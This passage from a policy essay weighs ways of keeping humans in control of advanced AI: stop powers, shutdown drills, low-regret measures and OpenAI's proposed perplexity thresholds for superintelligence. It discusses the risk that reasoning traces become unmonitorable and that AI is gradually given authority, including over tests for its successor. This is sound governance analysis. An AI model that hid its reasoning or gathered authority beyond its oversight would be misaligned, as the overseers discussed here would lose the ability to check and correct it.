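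Karnofsky's partial solution is for companies to publish rough commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with products. Critics would then spend less time complaining that the commitments lack rigour and more time checking how often companies revise them and whether they settle the open questions. This is sensible, but revising rules in the light of experience also led NASA to accept burned O-rings. Critics should therefore also record whether each revision tightened or loosened the rule, and what evidence the company gave for it.

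The other conflict is between giving someone the power to stop AI everywhere and keeping power spread widely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Either law would need an agency that could overrule any company. Such an agency is valuable if the main danger is one terrible choice by one developer. But if the danger is that institutions stop needing people, the agency is another powerful institution that people may not be able to influence, and it could decide who gets to use the most capable systems. MIRI's researchers concede that their treaty would create some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think there are more on the current path.

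The Great American AI Act has a smaller version of the same problem. It would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Companies would have a single set of rules, but if those rules proved too weak, no state could tighten them.

Under Plan A, governments jointly limit how fast AI improves, but many companies in many countries share the frontier. The AI Futures Project fears that if one company got far ahead, a tiny group of people, or one person, could control the world's only army of superintelligences. Spreading the technology reduces that danger but makes cheating easier, because a secret project could start from everyone else's published research. The plan therefore depends heavily on finding hidden chips.

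### What helps either way

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes measures worth taking even if the worst risks never appear. Each measure must target potentially irreversible harm, have little downside if the danger proves unlikely, and not penalise cautious companies. The recommendations include giving the government more insight into automated AI research, developing technology to verify agreements between countries that distrust each other, and helping society recover from disruption. Most of these would help whether control is lost through a few decisions or gradual drift. Countries could use verification tools to count work delegated to AI as well as chips, and a society that recovers quickly is better able to cope with switching an AI system off.

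But their criteria also include slowing the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeding it up. That suits their purpose of preparing for automated AI research. It is the wrong advice for someone who fears drift, because the rapid spread of AI that works well is how people would lose their influence. Whether a measure is "low-regret" therefore depends on which danger a person has in mind.

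Some measures serve both purposes more directly:

| Measure | If a few decisions matter most | If control erodes gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Regular shutdown drills | People find out whether the plan works before an emergency | Staff keep the skills to work without AI |
| Embedded evaluators who also count permissions | Deciders get independent evidence about dangerous models | Outsiders can see how much authority has moved to AI |
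| Machines may stop an AI system, but only people may restart it | A fast-moving problem doesn't have to wait for a meeting | People regularly have to choose whether to continue |
| Comparisons with a fixed starting point | A series of small improvements triggers a vote | Nobody can mistake the latest position for the original one |

Drills are probably the best value. A port that worked at half speed for one day a year would lose about 0.14% of its annual output. One day wouldn't keep its staff in practice, so the port would also need smaller exercises in between. Even a successful drill wouldn't show that the AI was safe.

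### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI has proposed a way to turn a gradual process into a series of decisions, but its earlier ideas mostly concerned pace. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual transition to AI smarter than humans would be better than a sudden one, because people would have time to adapt and make rules. Someone who fears drift would reply that people could also get used to losing control in that time. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a collective limit on how much the most capable AI could improve each year. Such a limit would slow progress without requiring anyone to decide whether to continue.

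OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits would apply even to perfectly aligned superintelligence, since something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling this "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

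OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor what the model is doing. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that, according to Brockman, researchers now read the reasoning models write out, but this may become less useful as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

The thresholds would be based largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Lower scores mean better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's scores on its own code. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, they can be converted into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token.

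| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could converse fluently |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could reason usefully step by step |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further major abilities, which he can't predict |

The proposal is appealing because it reverses the burden of proof. The developer has to show at certain thresholds that it is ready to continue, whereas without thresholds someone has to show that the next small improvement is dangerous. The exact positions of the thresholds can be somewhat arbitrary.

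The measure has serious problems, several of which Pachocki admits. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Microsoft's AI chief makes the same point, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The lowest possible score is also unknown. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in score will bring larger gains in intelligence, so evenly spaced thresholds would allow increasingly large jumps in ability between checks.

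Perplexity also mostly misses what developers do after pre-training. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mainly because the company trained them to reason. A threshold a little beyond GPT-4's score might therefore have let GPT-5.2 through without a check. Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity, and those would have to measure much of the improvement that perplexity misses.

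Nobody has set the first limit yet. Pachocki didn't say where it should be or when it might take effect, do Rosario (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Business Standard adds that governments would have to decide how to enforce such limits and whether to apply them across borders. Until they do, the proposal depends on competitors agreeing to hold back together. OpenAI complains that it already makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards.

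Even an excellent measure of intelligence would not show how much authority an AI has been given. A company could put a model well below the first threshold in charge of payroll, security and the tests for the model's successor. According to Business Today, Altman and Brockman strongly disagree with a gradual handover of control to AI, and Altman says companies must guard against accidental transfers as well as intentional ones. Thresholds on delegation would deal with this directly. For example, a developer might have to show that its staff could still check the work before AI led 30% of its research, and again at 50%. By its own ratings, Anthropic was already close to 30% in August, but outside evaluators would need to verify such figures before anyone relied on them.
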